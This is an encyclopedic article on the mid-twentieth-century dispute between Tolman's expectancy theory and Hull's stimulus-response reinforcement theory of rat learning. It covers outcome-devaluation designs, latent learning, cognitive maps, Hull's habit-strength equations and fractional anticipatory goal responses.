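# The Tolman–Hull dispute: does reinforcement build expectancies of outcomes or stimulus-response connections?

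## The question the two theories answered differently

The Tolman–Hull dispute was a disagreement among American experimental psychologists, at its height from the 1930s to the 1950s, about what an animal learns when reward changes its behaviour. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that the animal comes to expect particular events, such as finding food at the end of a certain path. Clark Hull, at Yale, held that reward strengthens connections between stimuli and responses, and can do so even if the animal knows nothing about the reward. Nearly all the evidence came from rats. The argument faded in the 1950s without being settled, and experiments from the 1980s onward persuaded most researchers that the same animal can learn in both ways. The same question now arises about AI systems trained by reward.

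### What a lever-pressing rat might have learned

Suppose a hungry rat spends half an hour a day in a small chamber with a lever on one wall. Whenever it presses the lever, a sucrose pellet drops into a tray. At first it presses by accident, while climbing or sniffing around. After some sessions it walks to the lever and presses steadily. Something in the rat has changed, and the change could be any of at least three things.

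The rat could have learned a link from the situation to pressing the lever. The sight of the lever, the smell of the chamber and hunger come to trigger the movement, just as a dark room makes a person reach for the light switch even during a power cut. Psychologists call this a stimulus-response (S-R) connection. The sucrose pellets helped to build the connection but are not part of it, so the rat need not have any representation of sucrose.

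The rat may instead have learned that pressing produces sucrose. This is an action-outcome association, where "outcome" means the particular event the action causes. This knowledge leads the rat to press only if it also wants sucrose. Dolan and Dayan, in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), therefore count behaviour as goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that result at the moment of choice.

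The remaining possibility is that the rat has learned nothing about pressing, only that this chamber, or this lever, goes with food, much as Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal went with food and salivated to it. A rat with this stimulus-outcome association may approach the lever, paw it and bite it, and so push it down. The counter then records a press, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the rat has learned that pressing produces food.

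All three structures produce the same rising curve of presses during training, and more sessions would not distinguish them, so the experimenter has to change something. One option is to make the outcome less attractive away from the lever. The rat eats sucrose pellets in another cage, an injection then makes it ill, and after a few rounds it refuses the pellets. Back in the chamber, a rat with only an S-R connection should press as before, because the illness has not changed that connection. A rat that knows pressing yields sucrose should press less, but so should a rat that merely associates the lever with sucrose, because the lever is now associated with something unpleasant.

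Another option is to give the rat pellets just as often when it does not press. A rat that has learned that pressing produces pellets should then press less, because pressing no longer gains it anything, while a rat that has only learned to expect food in the chamber has no reason to. But an S-R theorist can also explain a drop in pressing. Some of the free pellets arrive while the rat is grooming or sniffing, and if they strengthen those responses, the responses will compete with pressing.

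In a cleaner design, a rat pushes a single rod left for sucrose and right for grain, and the experimenter then makes the sucrose unappealing. A rat that has learned only stimulus-response connections should keep pushing both ways. A rat that knows only that the rod goes with food should push somewhat less in both directions. Only a rat that knows which push produces which food should stop pushing left and keep pushing right.

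If the rat still receives sucrose during the final test, the result is open to both explanations. The rat pushes left, tastes the spoiled pellet and stops, and the S-R theorist replies that an unpleasant consequence has just weakened the connection. Experimenters therefore test in extinction, with the food supply off, so that the rat can learn nothing new about the outcome. "Extinction" also refers to the decline in responding that follows. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food and runs less and less once the food is gone. Every rat eventually presses less in extinction, so a decline alone proves nothing. Experimenters instead compare responding for the spoiled outcome with responding for an outcome that kept its value, using either a second action or a second group of rats. No response produces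 food during the test, so the difference has to come from what the rats already knew.

### The law of effect

The S-R answer is older than Hull. Edward Thorndike, who watched cats escape from wooden boxes to reach food, gave it its standard form in the law of effect. Thorndike wrote in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction at once, or nearly so, become more firmly connected with that situation and so more likely to recur, while those that bring discomfort become less firmly connected. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. He also proposed a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, but later gave it a very minor place.

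In this scheme, the delay between an act and its reward matters a great deal. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He wrote that a cat would learn prompt escape fastest in the one-second box and would almost certainly never learn it in the five-hundred-second box.

Psychologists now call the strengthening of behaviour by what follows it reinforcement. In Thorndike's version, food strengthens the bond between a stimulus and a response but is not part of what the animal learns. The psychologist Eliot Hearst compares the food's effect to that of a catalyst, because it stamps in the bond without making the animal expect anything. The animal simply comes to "feel like" making the response. Many of Thorndike's contemporaries believed that the idea of an act, or of its result, tends by itself to produce the act. Thorndike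 denied this and argued that exercise and effect account for all learning. Anyone who believes in expectancies therefore has to explain how an idea of food makes a rat move. Hearst estimates that Thorndike's basic principle dominated theories of animal and human learning for the next 30 to 40 years.

The law of effect had critics from the start, and Postman reviewed their objections in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (1947). One was that the law was circular. Thorndike had defined a satisfying state as one the animal "does nothing to avoid, often doing such things as attain and preserve it". If we can find out what satisfies a cat only by seeing what it learns to do, then satisfaction cannot explain the learning. Postman thought the charge a little unfair but the danger real, because Thorndike and his associates had made no serious attempt to identify satisfiers independently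 of the learning experiment. The other objection was that the food arrives after the response is over, so it was unclear how food could strengthen the connection that produced the response. Thorndike answered that some physiological trace of the connection must persist for a moment, and Hull later used a lingering trace of the stimulus in the same way. Neither man could observe such a trace, and Postman judged the physiology on all sides speculative.

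Hull also had a partial answer to the circularity. He tied reinforcement to drive, the aroused state that accompanies a bodily need such as hunger or thirst. In his theory, food reinforces because eating reduces hunger, and an experimenter can make a rat hungry before any learning takes place by withholding food. By 1947, Postman wrote, defending or condemning the law of effect had become almost a symbol of which approach to learning a psychologist favoured. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) still treats the law as foundational, but separates two changes that the law can obscure, a rise in how often a rewarded behaviour occurs and a less well established fall in how much it varies.

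### Learning, performance and the maze

If a trained rat is fed until it will eat no more and then put back in the chamber, it will hardly press the lever. It has not forgotten anything, since it will press as before when it is hungry again the next day. Learning is the lasting change that experience leaves in the animal, while performance is what the animal does on a given occasion. Experimenters observe only performance and have to infer learning from it.

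Both theories depended on this distinction between learning and performance. For Hull, as Goodman explains in *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), the probability of a response depended on both drive and habit strength, so a rat with a strong habit could fail to act on it if it wasn't hungry. Drive also affected behavior before any learning. According to Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, which set out his system as of November 1949, an animal is born with connections that, under stimulation and drive, evoke responses more likely to end the need than responses chosen at random. Tolman took the distinction further and held that a rat could know its way around a place and show no sign of it until it had a reason to go somewhere. This made both theories hard to refute, because a rat that fails to perform may have learned nothing, or may have learned a great deal and lack the motive.

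Most of the early experiments used mazes rather than levers. The experimenter usually puts a hungry rat in a start box that opens onto alleys, some on the path to a goal box and others blind. The rat wanders until it reaches the goal box and eats the food there. It gets one trial a day. The experimenter counts each entry into a blind alley as an error, times the run, and plots the group's averages. Over days, the errors and times fall until the rat goes from start to goal in a few seconds without a wrong turn. Dolan and Dayan note that everyone in the dispute accepted these basic facts but disagreed about their cause.

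The same three structures apply to the maze. At a given junction, the rat may simply turn right, it may know that turning right leads to food, or it may associate food with the corner of the room by the window and head that way. These possibilities are harder to distinguish in a maze than with a lever. An experimenter cannot easily control which stimuli a moving animal receives, and rats may have special mechanisms for dealing with space that reveal little about reward learning in general. Dolan and Dayan give these reasons, along with the possibility that the rat is merely approaching a place it associates with food, for the later move to tasks that did not involve navigation.

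### Two critics of Watson

Tolman (1886–1959) and Hull (1884–1952) were both behaviourists. John Watson's *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913) had called for an objective natural science that aims to predict and control behaviour and does not depend on introspection. Both men started from this programme but thought Watson had carried it out badly.

Tolman met Watson's work as a graduate student at Harvard and found it a relief from introspective psychology. According to Goodman, though, he disliked Watson's treatment of each stimulus and each response as an isolated unit. Tolman thought a rat in a maze must be learning a layout, but he did not conclude that psychologists should go back to introspection. Ritchie, in his memoir *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), credits him with being the first to see that purpose and knowledge had to be studied by experiment.

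Hull's conversion to behaviourism was odder, because it came through one of Watson's critics. At Wisconsin he arranged a year's visit by Kurt Koffka, a leader of the German Gestalt school, which explained behaviour by organised wholes. Koffka spent most of the year attacking Watson. According to Beach's *Clark Leonard Hull* (1959), Hull came away persuaded that Watson had made a weaker case for behaviourism than the facts allowed, and he decided to make the case himself. He wanted a moderate number of quantitative laws from which all the complex behaviour of individuals would follow. To avoid reading human feelings into animals, he advised colleagues to think of the organism as a self-maintaining robot. He and his ally Kenneth Spence wanted to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*.

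| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1929 | Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, publishes the first latent-learning experiment, on rats that explore a maze without food; Hull moves to Yale |
| 1932 | Tolman publishes *Purposive Behavior* |
| 1943 | Hull publishes *Principles of Behavior* |
| 1946 | Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish compare how fast rats learn places and turns |
| 1948 | Tolman sets out his idea of the cognitive map |
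| 1951–52 | Hull publishes a heavily revised theory and dies the following year |
| 1950s | Many researchers give up hope of settling the dispute by experiment |
| 1981 | Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson report what rats do at a lever after the food has lost its value |
| 1985 | Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla publish further devaluation experiments |

### Reinforcement, content and movement

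The argument lasted so long partly because it mixed three questions together: whether learning requires reinforcement, whether the animal learns a connection to a response or knowledge of an outcome, and how learning turns into movement. Hull and Tolman each answered all three, and it was tempting to treat evidence against any one answer as evidence against the whole set.

A theorist's view of what is learned does not settle whether learning requires reward. Edwin Guthrie was as firm an S-R theorist as Hull, but he thought a connection forms whenever a stimulus and a response occur together, with or without reward. A theorist could also hold that rats learn expectancies but need reward to do so, because they form expectancies only about events that matter to them. A rat that learns a maze without food is therefore a problem for Hull's view of reinforcement but not for Guthrie's, and it does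 not establish that the rat has a map. Devaluing the food pellets after training can show whether a rat knows what its action produces, but not whether it would have learned without them, since it earned pellets throughout training.

An S-R connection ends in a response, so Hull's theory already accounted for movement. Tolman needed another principle to explain how a rat that knows food lies to the left comes to turn left. But Hull also had to explain why a rat whose connections contain nothing about the future so often behaves as if it were heading for food it cannot yet see.

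## Tolman's case: learning builds expectancies

Tolman revised his theory for nearly forty years but always held that a rat in a maze learns what leads to what, and that this knowledge does not commit it to any particular movement. He called his approach purposive behaviourism and set it out most fully in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932).

### Purpose without introspection

A hungry rat in a maze keeps going until it reaches food, and its route improves from day to day. Tolman called this behaviour purposive because an observer can see both the persistence and the improvement, without having to suppose that the rat feels anything. He called the improvement docility, in the old sense of teachability. *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning* (Lambert, 1956) includes docility in a formal version of the theory, along with demand (roughly, wanting something) and expectation.

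Watson had described behaviour as muscle contractions and gland secretions. Tolman thought this was the wrong level, and in 1922 he asked for "a behaviorism which shall be not a mere physiology" (Delmore, 2024, *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*). He put what he called intervening variables between stimulus and response. These are unobserved quantities, such as a demand for food, that a theorist can tie to things an experimenter sets or measures, such as hours without food and choices at a junction.

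### Signs and what they lead to

In 1937 Tolman described rats that learn to pull in food on a string. The experimenter lets a hungry rat eat from a pan, then slowly draws the pan away so that the rat clutches at it. The experimenter repeats this over longer distances, until the rat pulls the pan in by its string from 50 centimetres away.

Tolman said that such a rat had acquired a sign-gestalt expectation. The string is the sign, pulling is the "behaviour-route", and the food pan is the "significate", or thing signified. He used the word "gestalt" because the rat learns the three as one whole. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), Tolman insisted that such an expectation needs neither words nor consciousness. He described it as a "set", or readiness, for a certain sequence of objects in the environment.

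In this theory, food gives a hungry rat a reason to use what it knows. The rat also comes to expect food, much as it comes to expect a white wall round the next corner. But food does not stamp in the turns that came before it, so a rat could learn the layout of a maze without ever eating there. The latent-learning experiments were designed to test this prediction.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, explain the idea with a person who reads and believes a sign saying there is bread in the kitchen. If she isn't hungry, she does nothing, but nobody would deny that she expects bread to be there. If she is hungry, she still has no fixed response, because what she does depends on where she starts.

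### The switchboard and the map room

In 1948 Tolman compared the rat, as stimulus-response theorists saw it, to a telephone exchange. In this picture, switches connect incoming calls from the sense organs, stomach and muscles to outgoing lines, which carry messages to the legs. Learning makes some connections easier and others harder. Tolman joked that if a fall in hunger strengthens connections, as Hull thought, the satisfied part of the rat must call the operator and tell her to hold that connection. Hull had used the same image seriously in 1943, in a passage quoted by Delmore, when he described the brain as "a kind of automatic switchboard".

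Tolman compared the nervous system to a map control room. He agreed that stimuli reach the rat and eventually lead to its movements, but he denied that each stimulus has its own direct connection to a response. In his view, the nervous system admits only some stimuli and processes them into "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment", which then determines what the animal does.

These maps could be narrow or broad. A strip map connects the animal's present position to the goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers more of the surroundings, so the animal can still find a suitable route from a new starting point or when the old path is closed. Either kind can be mistaken. Both produce the same runs during ordinary training, so only a change in the maze can show which one a rat has. A rat with a strip map is hard to tell from a rat with a chain of S-R connections, because blocking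 the path disrupts both. But a strip map includes the food at the end of the path, so a rat that has one should stop running when it no longer wants the food.

Tolman listed four conditions that produce narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of one path, and motivation or frustration that is too strong. He applied the condition of excessive motivation or frustration to people, and argued that frustrated groups turn on outsiders because they no longer see what causes their troubles.

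Shortcuts and latent learning were Tolman's best-known evidence, but other experiments bore on his claim that the animal actively selects what goes into the map. In one, run by a Berkeley doctoral student named Hudson, a hungry rat ate from a cup mounted on a striped pattern and got an electric shock when it touched the cup. After a single shock most rats avoided the pattern, even weeks later, and some piled sawdust over it. Hudson noticed that the rats seemed to look around after the shock to see what had hit them. He then rigged the cage so that the lights went out at the moment of the shock and the pattern and cup dropped out of sight within a second. A day later, many of these rats showed no avoidance of the pattern. This is hard to explain with a simple S-R account, since the rat had been looking at the stripes right up to the shock.

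Another Berkeley psychologist, David Krech, gave rats a series of four choices between doors that differed in position and lighting, and arranged the correct doors at random so that no rule would work. Individual rats still chose systematically, taking nearly all the right-hand doors for a while, then nearly all the left-hand ones, then the dark ones. Krech called these runs hypotheses. They are weaker evidence than Hudson's result because, as an S-R theorist would expect, a few chance successes on the right could strengthen turning right for a time. Tolman granted that neither experiment showed how broad a rat's map was.

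### Guthrie's complaint

A rat could have an excellent map and still not move. Guthrie complained in his textbook *The Psychology of Learning* (1935) that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought" and doesn't explain how it gets to the food box.

Guthrie made the point more exactly two years later in *Tolman on Associative Learning*. He wrote that Tolman could get from an expectation to a movement only by adding the principle that a suitably motivated animal tends to treat the nearer object in whatever way gets it to, or keeps it from, the more distant one. Guthrie thought he could predict the movement directly. An untrained rat already pulls back on a pan that is slipping away and seizes a jiggled string. The experimenter uses these reactions to get the rat pulling while it is hungry and can see the string. The next time, hunger and the sight of the string are enough to make it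 pull. The food matters because it ends the hunger. A rat that has eaten its fill cannot learn to do something else while hungry and looking at the string, so the old association is still intact when hunger returns, perhaps weeks later.

Guthrie accepted that things become signs of other things. He did not mind Tolman calling it an expectation when a rat still salivates and chews a little on the next trial, though he would not use the word himself. But he had often seen himself react to signals in quite unsuitable ways, and Tolman's list of kinds of learning seemed to him to fit only "very nice and very wise people". B. F. Skinner, another behaviourist, wrote in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation that if we say an animal acts because it expects food, we exchange the task of explaining learned behaviour for the task of explaining expectancy.

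Tolman conceded a good deal in his 1938 reply, including that animals and people learn many stupid things. His main counterexample was latent learning, in which rats learn even though they make correct responses hardly more often than wrong ones. He also thought that a rat first pulls the string in because it has just "got" the expectation. He based this on watching the animals and called it "pretty awful anthropomorphism". This is weak evidence, since an onlooker sees only the pull. The reply does not address the extra principle that Guthrie had singled out.

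By 1946 Tolman and his colleagues had admitted that the usual statements of the theory defined expectation so loosely that it meant the same as a response tendency. On those statements, a rat expects food at a place if it runs down its training path when it is hungry and back on that path. Hull could accept this definition. Tolman and his colleagues replaced it with a more demanding one. Suppose the rat is hungry and back on its training path, but the path is blocked and other paths lead away, one of them straight towards the place where the food was. The rat expects food there if and only if it takes the direct path.

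This definition separates the two theories, and experiments can test whether any rats satisfy it. It works less well as an answer to Guthrie, because it accounts for the rat's movement only by including movement in the meaning of "expects". It also covers only expectations about places, so it doesn't apply to what a rat expects when it presses a lever.

### An expectancy with three terms

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, psychologists at the University of Minnesota, gave a more general answer in 1953 and 1954. Hull's unit of learning consists of a stimulus and a response, and they added a third term for the stimulus that follows. They wrote this expectancy as S₁R₁S₂, meaning that in situation S₁, response R₁ leads to stimulus S₂. The expectancy grows stronger every time the sequence occurs, but by less each time. It weakens when the response occurs and S₂ does not follow. It grows faster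 if S₂ matters to the animal, so reward can speed up learning but is not required for it.

A separate rule produces movement:

tendency to make R₁ in S₁ = strength of the expectancy S₁R₁S₂ × value of S₂

The value of S₂ is the animal's present need multiplied by its cathexis, the attachment it has formed to that kind of object.

Suppose a rat stands at a junction with food to the left and water to the right. It has been left more often, so its expectancy of food has a strength of 0.8 and its expectancy of water a strength of 0.6. (The numbers are invented.)

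| State of the rat | Value of food | Value of water | Tendency to turn left | Tendency to turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry only | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungry, but this food has made it ill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two expectancies are the same in every row. The rat changes direction between the first row and the second without learning anything new about the maze, and in the third it does nothing, although it knows where everything is. The last row is the outcome-devaluation test, which nobody ran properly with a lever until decades later.

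MacCorquodale and Meehl also proposed a rule for inference. Suppose a rat has learned that turning left leads to a white box, and the experimenter then puts it directly into the white box with food there. Under this rule, the rat comes to expect that turning left leads to food, although it has never turned left and found any. A two-term stimulus-response connection does not allow this inference, because the turn has never been rewarded.

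The rule therefore explains how the rat gets from what it has learned to what it does, but the rule is a postulate, as Guthrie had said it would have to be. Hull also needed a postulate, since he too multiplied what the animal had learned by its motivation. Tolman's theory was so informal that some critics doubted whether anyone could deduce latent learning, his most important evidence, from it at all. It took a formal system like Lambert's to derive at least some versions of latent learning.

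In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram tried to fill the same gap in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They proposed that an organism's picture of the world guides action through plans, which are hierarchies of instructions. The organism compares the present state with the one it wants, acts, and compares again until the two match. In their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, they sided with the cognitive theorists but found it odd that Tolman had defended the cognitive position almost entirely with rats, "surely one of the least promising areas in which to investigate intellectual accomplishments".

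### More than one kind of learning

In the 1938 exchange Tolman still wanted a single principle, and he thought it would be easier to make "dumb" conditioning a subordinate variety of expectation than the other way round. By 1949 he had given this up. In *There Is More Than One Kind of Learning* he distinguished six kinds, including sign-gestalt expectations, which he now called field expectancies. He still denied that field expectancies needed reinforcement. But he allowed that reducing a need, Hull's mechanism, probably helps attach an animal to particular goals, and he tentatively accepted Guthrie's account of how it learns patterns of movement.

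This was a large concession. If an animal can learn in several ways, the fact that a rat repeats a turn mechanically in one experiment is not evidence against expectancies in another. Allowing several kinds of learning makes the theory more plausible, but also harder to refute unless its defenders specify beforehand which kind each task will involve.

### Were the maps in the rat's head?

Most psychologists and historians now read the 1948 article as an early theory of mental representation, in which the rat carries and consults an internal model of its surroundings. Delmore argues that this reads later cognitive science back into Tolman. The article began as a lecture at a Berkeley occasion in Tolman's honour, and he hardly mentioned maps again in his career. MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that the maps were metaphors for bridging "some very serious axiomatic gaps". In 1949 Tolman published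 a diagram with a part labelled "cognitive map", but it shows a person who is kept from a sexual goal by punishment and turns to aggression, and it includes no layout of a place. In 1959, writing about expectancies and the "performance vectors" that were supposed to turn them into action, he called the whole apparatus "merely an aid to thinking".

According to Delmore, a map was a psychologist's tool for showing which psychological causes bear on a choice. A footnote in the 1946 paper gives this reading some support, though Delmore does not use it. There, Tolman and colleagues explain that they define only what it is for a rat to expect food somewhere. They see no need to say what an expectation is, just as a physicist can say that a body has a charge without saying what a charge is.

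But the same paper holds that a rat that takes the shortcut must have abstract knowledge of where the food is, separate from its knowledge of any path. In 1948 Tolman wrote that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore takes "field map" to be a term for the diagrams Tolman had been drawing since the early 1930s. That may be right about the phrase, but it does not explain why Tolman placed the map in the brain. Tolman seems to have been much less cautious about what his theoretical terms referred to when he wrote about rats than when he wrote about method.

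## Hull's case: reinforcement strengthens stimulus-response connections

Hull agreed with Tolman that a rat in a maze behaves as though it has a purpose and knows something about where it is going. But Tolman put expectation among his theory's basic terms, whereas Hull wanted to begin with stimuli, responses and bodily needs, and to deduce purpose and knowledge from them, much as Euclid deduced facts about triangles.

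### Purpose as a theorem

In September 1936 Hull gave his address as retiring president of the American Psychological Association, published as *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (Hull, 1937). He contrasted two writers. The psychologist Albert Weiss had compared purposive behaviour to a raindrop, which reaches the sea by falling from leaf to ground to stream, although nothing in it aims at the sea. The physicist Arthur Eddington thought nobody could get from ether and electrons to a rational, morally responsible person. Hull complained that neither man had produced a theory, so there was nothing to test.

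He then offered a small one, with 18 definitions, six postulates and 13 theorems. The definitions turn mental words into behavioural ones. For example, a reaction is "correct" if it ends in reinforcement and "incorrect" if it ends in extinction. Hull deduced from the postulates that an animal will repeat a mistake several times, then try something else even though nothing around it has changed.

Hull also deduced that an animal can give up even when the right response is available to it. Suppose the wrong response is strong and the right one is only just strong enough to occur. The animal repeatedly makes the wrong response without reward, and that response weakens. Some of the weakening spreads to the right response, which becomes too weak to occur, so the animal stops trying. Hull valued this theorem because nobody had yet done the experiment to test it. He did not deny that consciousness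 exists, but he had found no theorem that was easier to prove by assuming it.

Hull meant his advice to think of the organism as a self-maintaining robot fairly literally. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) describes the learning machines that he and others built from 1929 onward. In the first machine, which Hull made with the chemist H. D. Baernstein, push buttons stood for stimuli and a lamp stood for the response. One button lit the lamp from the start, as food makes a dog salivate. When a second button was pressed and then the original one, tubes of toluene and mercury heated up until the mercury rose and closed a new circuit. After that, the second button lit the lamp on its own.

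Cordeschi points out that two different principles from Pavlov's theory could account for the same behaviour in the machine. This weakness applies to the whole approach. A machine that learns like a dog shows that a mechanism can be enough to produce the behaviour, but the dog may work in some other way.

Hull had already tried to derive foresight from stimulus-response connections in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930). Suppose a rustle, a shadow and a bite regularly come in that order, and the animal responds to each. Each response produces sensations of movement, which are present when the next event arrives. After some repetitions, the sensations from one response are enough to trigger the next response, and the chain can run by itself. If it runs faster than the events, the animal flees before the bite.

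Hull used the term "pure stimulus acts" for the responses in the middle of the chain, whose only use is to trigger later ones. His everyday example was buttoning a coat with one hand. Most people cannot say which movement comes last, but they can find out by letting the hand go through the motions without a button.

### Habit and drive

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), drive reduction, such as the fall in hunger after a meal, strengthens the connection between the sight of a junction and the turn the rat made there. Hull called the strength of such a connection habit strength. The version in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* is

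H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

where N is the number of reinforced trials and a is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Each trial closes the same fraction of the gap between the present strength and the maximum, so early trials add a lot and later ones very little.

Hull multiplied habit strength by drive, D, to get reaction potential, E:

E = D × H

Hull expected constants such as *a* to differ between species and between individuals, so the numbers here are only illustrative. In this example, each reinforced trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, which makes *a* about 0.046, and strong hunger is a drive of 1.

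| Reinforced trials | Habit strength | E when sated (D = 0) | E when mildly hungry (D = 0.5) | E when very hungry (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

A response occurs only if its reaction potential is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a rat with five reinforced trials does not turn when mildly hungry but turns left when very hungry. A very hungry rat with ten trials has a stronger tendency to turn than a mildly hungry rat with forty. When several responses compete, the one with the highest reaction potential at that moment occurs. Hull assumed that reaction potentials fluctuate, so a response that is usually weaker sometimes occurs.

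Because Hull multiplies habit strength by drive, a hungrier rat should appear to learn a maze faster than a less hungry rat with the same habits. Suppose the habit of turning left has a strength of 0.6 and the habit of turning right has a strength of 0.4. The gap in reaction potential is 0.1 in the mildly hungry rat and 0.2 in the very hungry one, so fluctuations should cause fewer errors in the very hungry rat.

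Hull put more effort into measuring drive than this simple scale suggests. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, he used a Yale dissertation by H. G. Yamaguchi to estimate that drive rises steadily for about the first three hours without food, levels off, and then climbs to a maximum at about 59 hours. Starvation then weakens the animal, and by about 100 hours drive has fallen back to the threshold.

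Drive energises every habit the rat has, so it cannot by itself explain why a rat goes one way for food and another for water. Hull proposed that each drive also produces its own sensations, which he called the drive stimulus. When a hungry rat turns left and eats, reinforcement connects its hunger pangs to the left turn, and a dry mouth becomes connected to the right turn in the same way when a thirsty rat drinks there. This account predicts the same choices as MacCorquodale and Meehl's expectancies, but does not require the rat to know what lies at the end of either arm.

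Drive reduction also explains the order in which errors disappear. Turns near the goal come just before the food, so reinforcement strengthens them most. The encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L* credits Hull with correctly inferring that rats would eliminate errors from the goal backwards.

Hull thought that habits were more or less permanent once formed, partly because his experiments on hypnosis had given him striking evidence of how long memories last. To explain extinction, he therefore added the assumption that unrewarded responding builds up an inhibition that suppresses the habit. Some of this inhibition fades with rest, which is why an extinguished response partly returns the next day.

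### Incentive motivation

In the 1943 theory, a larger or quicker reward produced a stronger habit. Habits change gradually, so a rat that suddenly starts to get a bigger meal should speed up only gradually. In fact rats adjusted quickly, as Leo Crespi's experiments showed. Hull decided that the size of the reward affects how strongly the rat is motivated, and he added a term K, for incentive motivation. By 1949 the equation was

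E = D × V × K × J × H

where V depends on the intensity of the stimulus and J on the delay before the reward. K rises with the weight of the food, by smaller and smaller amounts.

Suppose a very hungry rat has a habit strength of 0.88, and V and J are both 1. If a small meal gives a K of 0.5, the rat's reaction potential is 0.44. A larger meal that raises K to 0.8 raises the reaction potential to 0.70 without changing the habit.

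This moved Hull closer to Tolman, since the quality of the goal now affected how the rat acted on what it had learned. But reinforcement was still necessary for habits to form. K is also only a number, so sucrose in one arm and grain in the other could have the same K, and the equation would not distinguish a rat heading for one from a rat heading for the other. The equation also does not explain how a meal at the end of the maze can energise a rat that is still at the beginning.

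### A fragment of eating

Hull had worked out a possible answer to both problems years before he introduced K. Gondra (2009), in *Neoconductismo y Teoría de la Gestalt*, traces this answer through Hull's notebooks. In November 1926 Hull predicted that a hungry rat placed at the entrance of a familiar maze would begin to salivate and make tiny mouth movements like those of eating. He was trying to explain why practised sequences get shorter. Responses made near the goal tend to shift earlier, but a rat cannot make its last turn at the first junction, because the maze does not allow it and the movements conflict. It can chew and salivate early because neither conflicts with running.

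In 1930, while thinking about the Gestalt claim that goals attract animals, Hull saw that these movements could be useful to his theory. He called them fractional anticipatory goal responses, or r_G. The derivation in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* runs as follows.

A hungry rat runs through a maze and eats at the end. Most of the eating response, such as biting and swallowing, requires food, but a small part, such as salivating or moving the tongue, does not. Because the rat is hungry while it eats, hunger sensations become attached to both parts. The rat is also hungry from the start of the maze, so on later runs these sensations evoke the small part, r_G, all the way along, while the large part occurs only when the rat reaches the food.

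Like any response, r_G produces sensations, which Hull wrote as s_G. A rat that is already salivating and moving its tongue can feel itself doing so. These sensations are present each time the rat makes a turn that leads to food, and reinforcement follows. So s_G becomes attached to those turns, just as the sight of a junction does. The feeling of beginning to eat then helps produce the movements that bring the rat to the food.

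Hull thought r_G was the physical basis "of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". By his definition, an animal anticipates food if this fragment of eating is active throughout the behaviour that leads to the food. He used r_G to explain why Otto Tinklepaugh's monkeys often refused food they would normally eat when they had worked for a different kind. In his account, the substitute does not allow the response that has already begun, so that response is extinguished, and the effect spreads to eating the substitute.

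### "Food on the left"

Suppose a maze has a white arm on the left that leads to food and a black arm on the right that leads to nothing. After some days, the white walls evoke r_G strongly because the rat has eaten soon after seeing them, while the black walls evoke it weakly because the rat has never eaten there. When the rat pauses at the junction and faces left, it salivates and makes faint chewing movements. The sensations from these movements and the salivation, together with the sight of the white arm, trigger the approach. When the rat faces right, little happens. An observer would say that the rat expects food on the left.

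*Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, calls this "a wildly complex explanation" for something apparently simple. But it solves a problem Guthrie saw in Tolman's theory, which left the rat buried in thought, without explaining how expectation leads to movement. In Hull's account, anticipating food is a response that produces stimuli, and those stimuli trigger movements.

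In this maze r_G adds little to what simpler connections can do, because reinforcement has strengthened the left turn anyway. r_G matters more if the left arm holds sucrose and the right arm holds grain. The rat is equally hungry in both arms, so the drive stimulus cannot distinguish them. The rat can head for sucrose in particular only if the first movements of eating sucrose differ from those of eating grain, and feel different to the rat. Hull's account of specific expectations therefore requires a distinct fragment for each outcome an animal can tell apart.

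### Families of habits

Tolman and his colleagues later defined a rat as expecting food at a place if it takes a direct path there when its usual path is blocked. Hull had already proposed how S-R connections could produce such behaviour. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, Hull (1934) defined a habit family as a group of sequences that begin with the same stimulus and end with the same response. For example, walking round the left side of a pool of water on a footpath and walking round the right side belong to one family. The family forms a hierarchy because the animal prefers some members, usually the shorter ones.

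Gondra found the idea in Hull's notebooks, as an imaginary experiment. An animal learns to get food either by pulling a ring or by lifting a bar, and to get water either by climbing a platform or by crossing a grating. It then learns to reach a mate by pulling the ring. Hull expected that if the experimenter took the ring away, the animal would lift the bar, because the two actions were already linked as ways of getting food.

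r_G links the routes in a family. In one of Hull's examples, s_G already has a connection of strength 8 to the first step of a short route and of strength 4 to the first step of a long one. The animal enters a new place and, by chance, reaches the goal a few times by the long route. These runs attach r_G to the new starting point and also directly strengthen the long route, to about 5. The next time the animal pauses at the start, r_G occurs and s_G follows. The animal then takes the short route because its strength of 8 exceeds the long route's 5, even though the animal has never taken the short route there.

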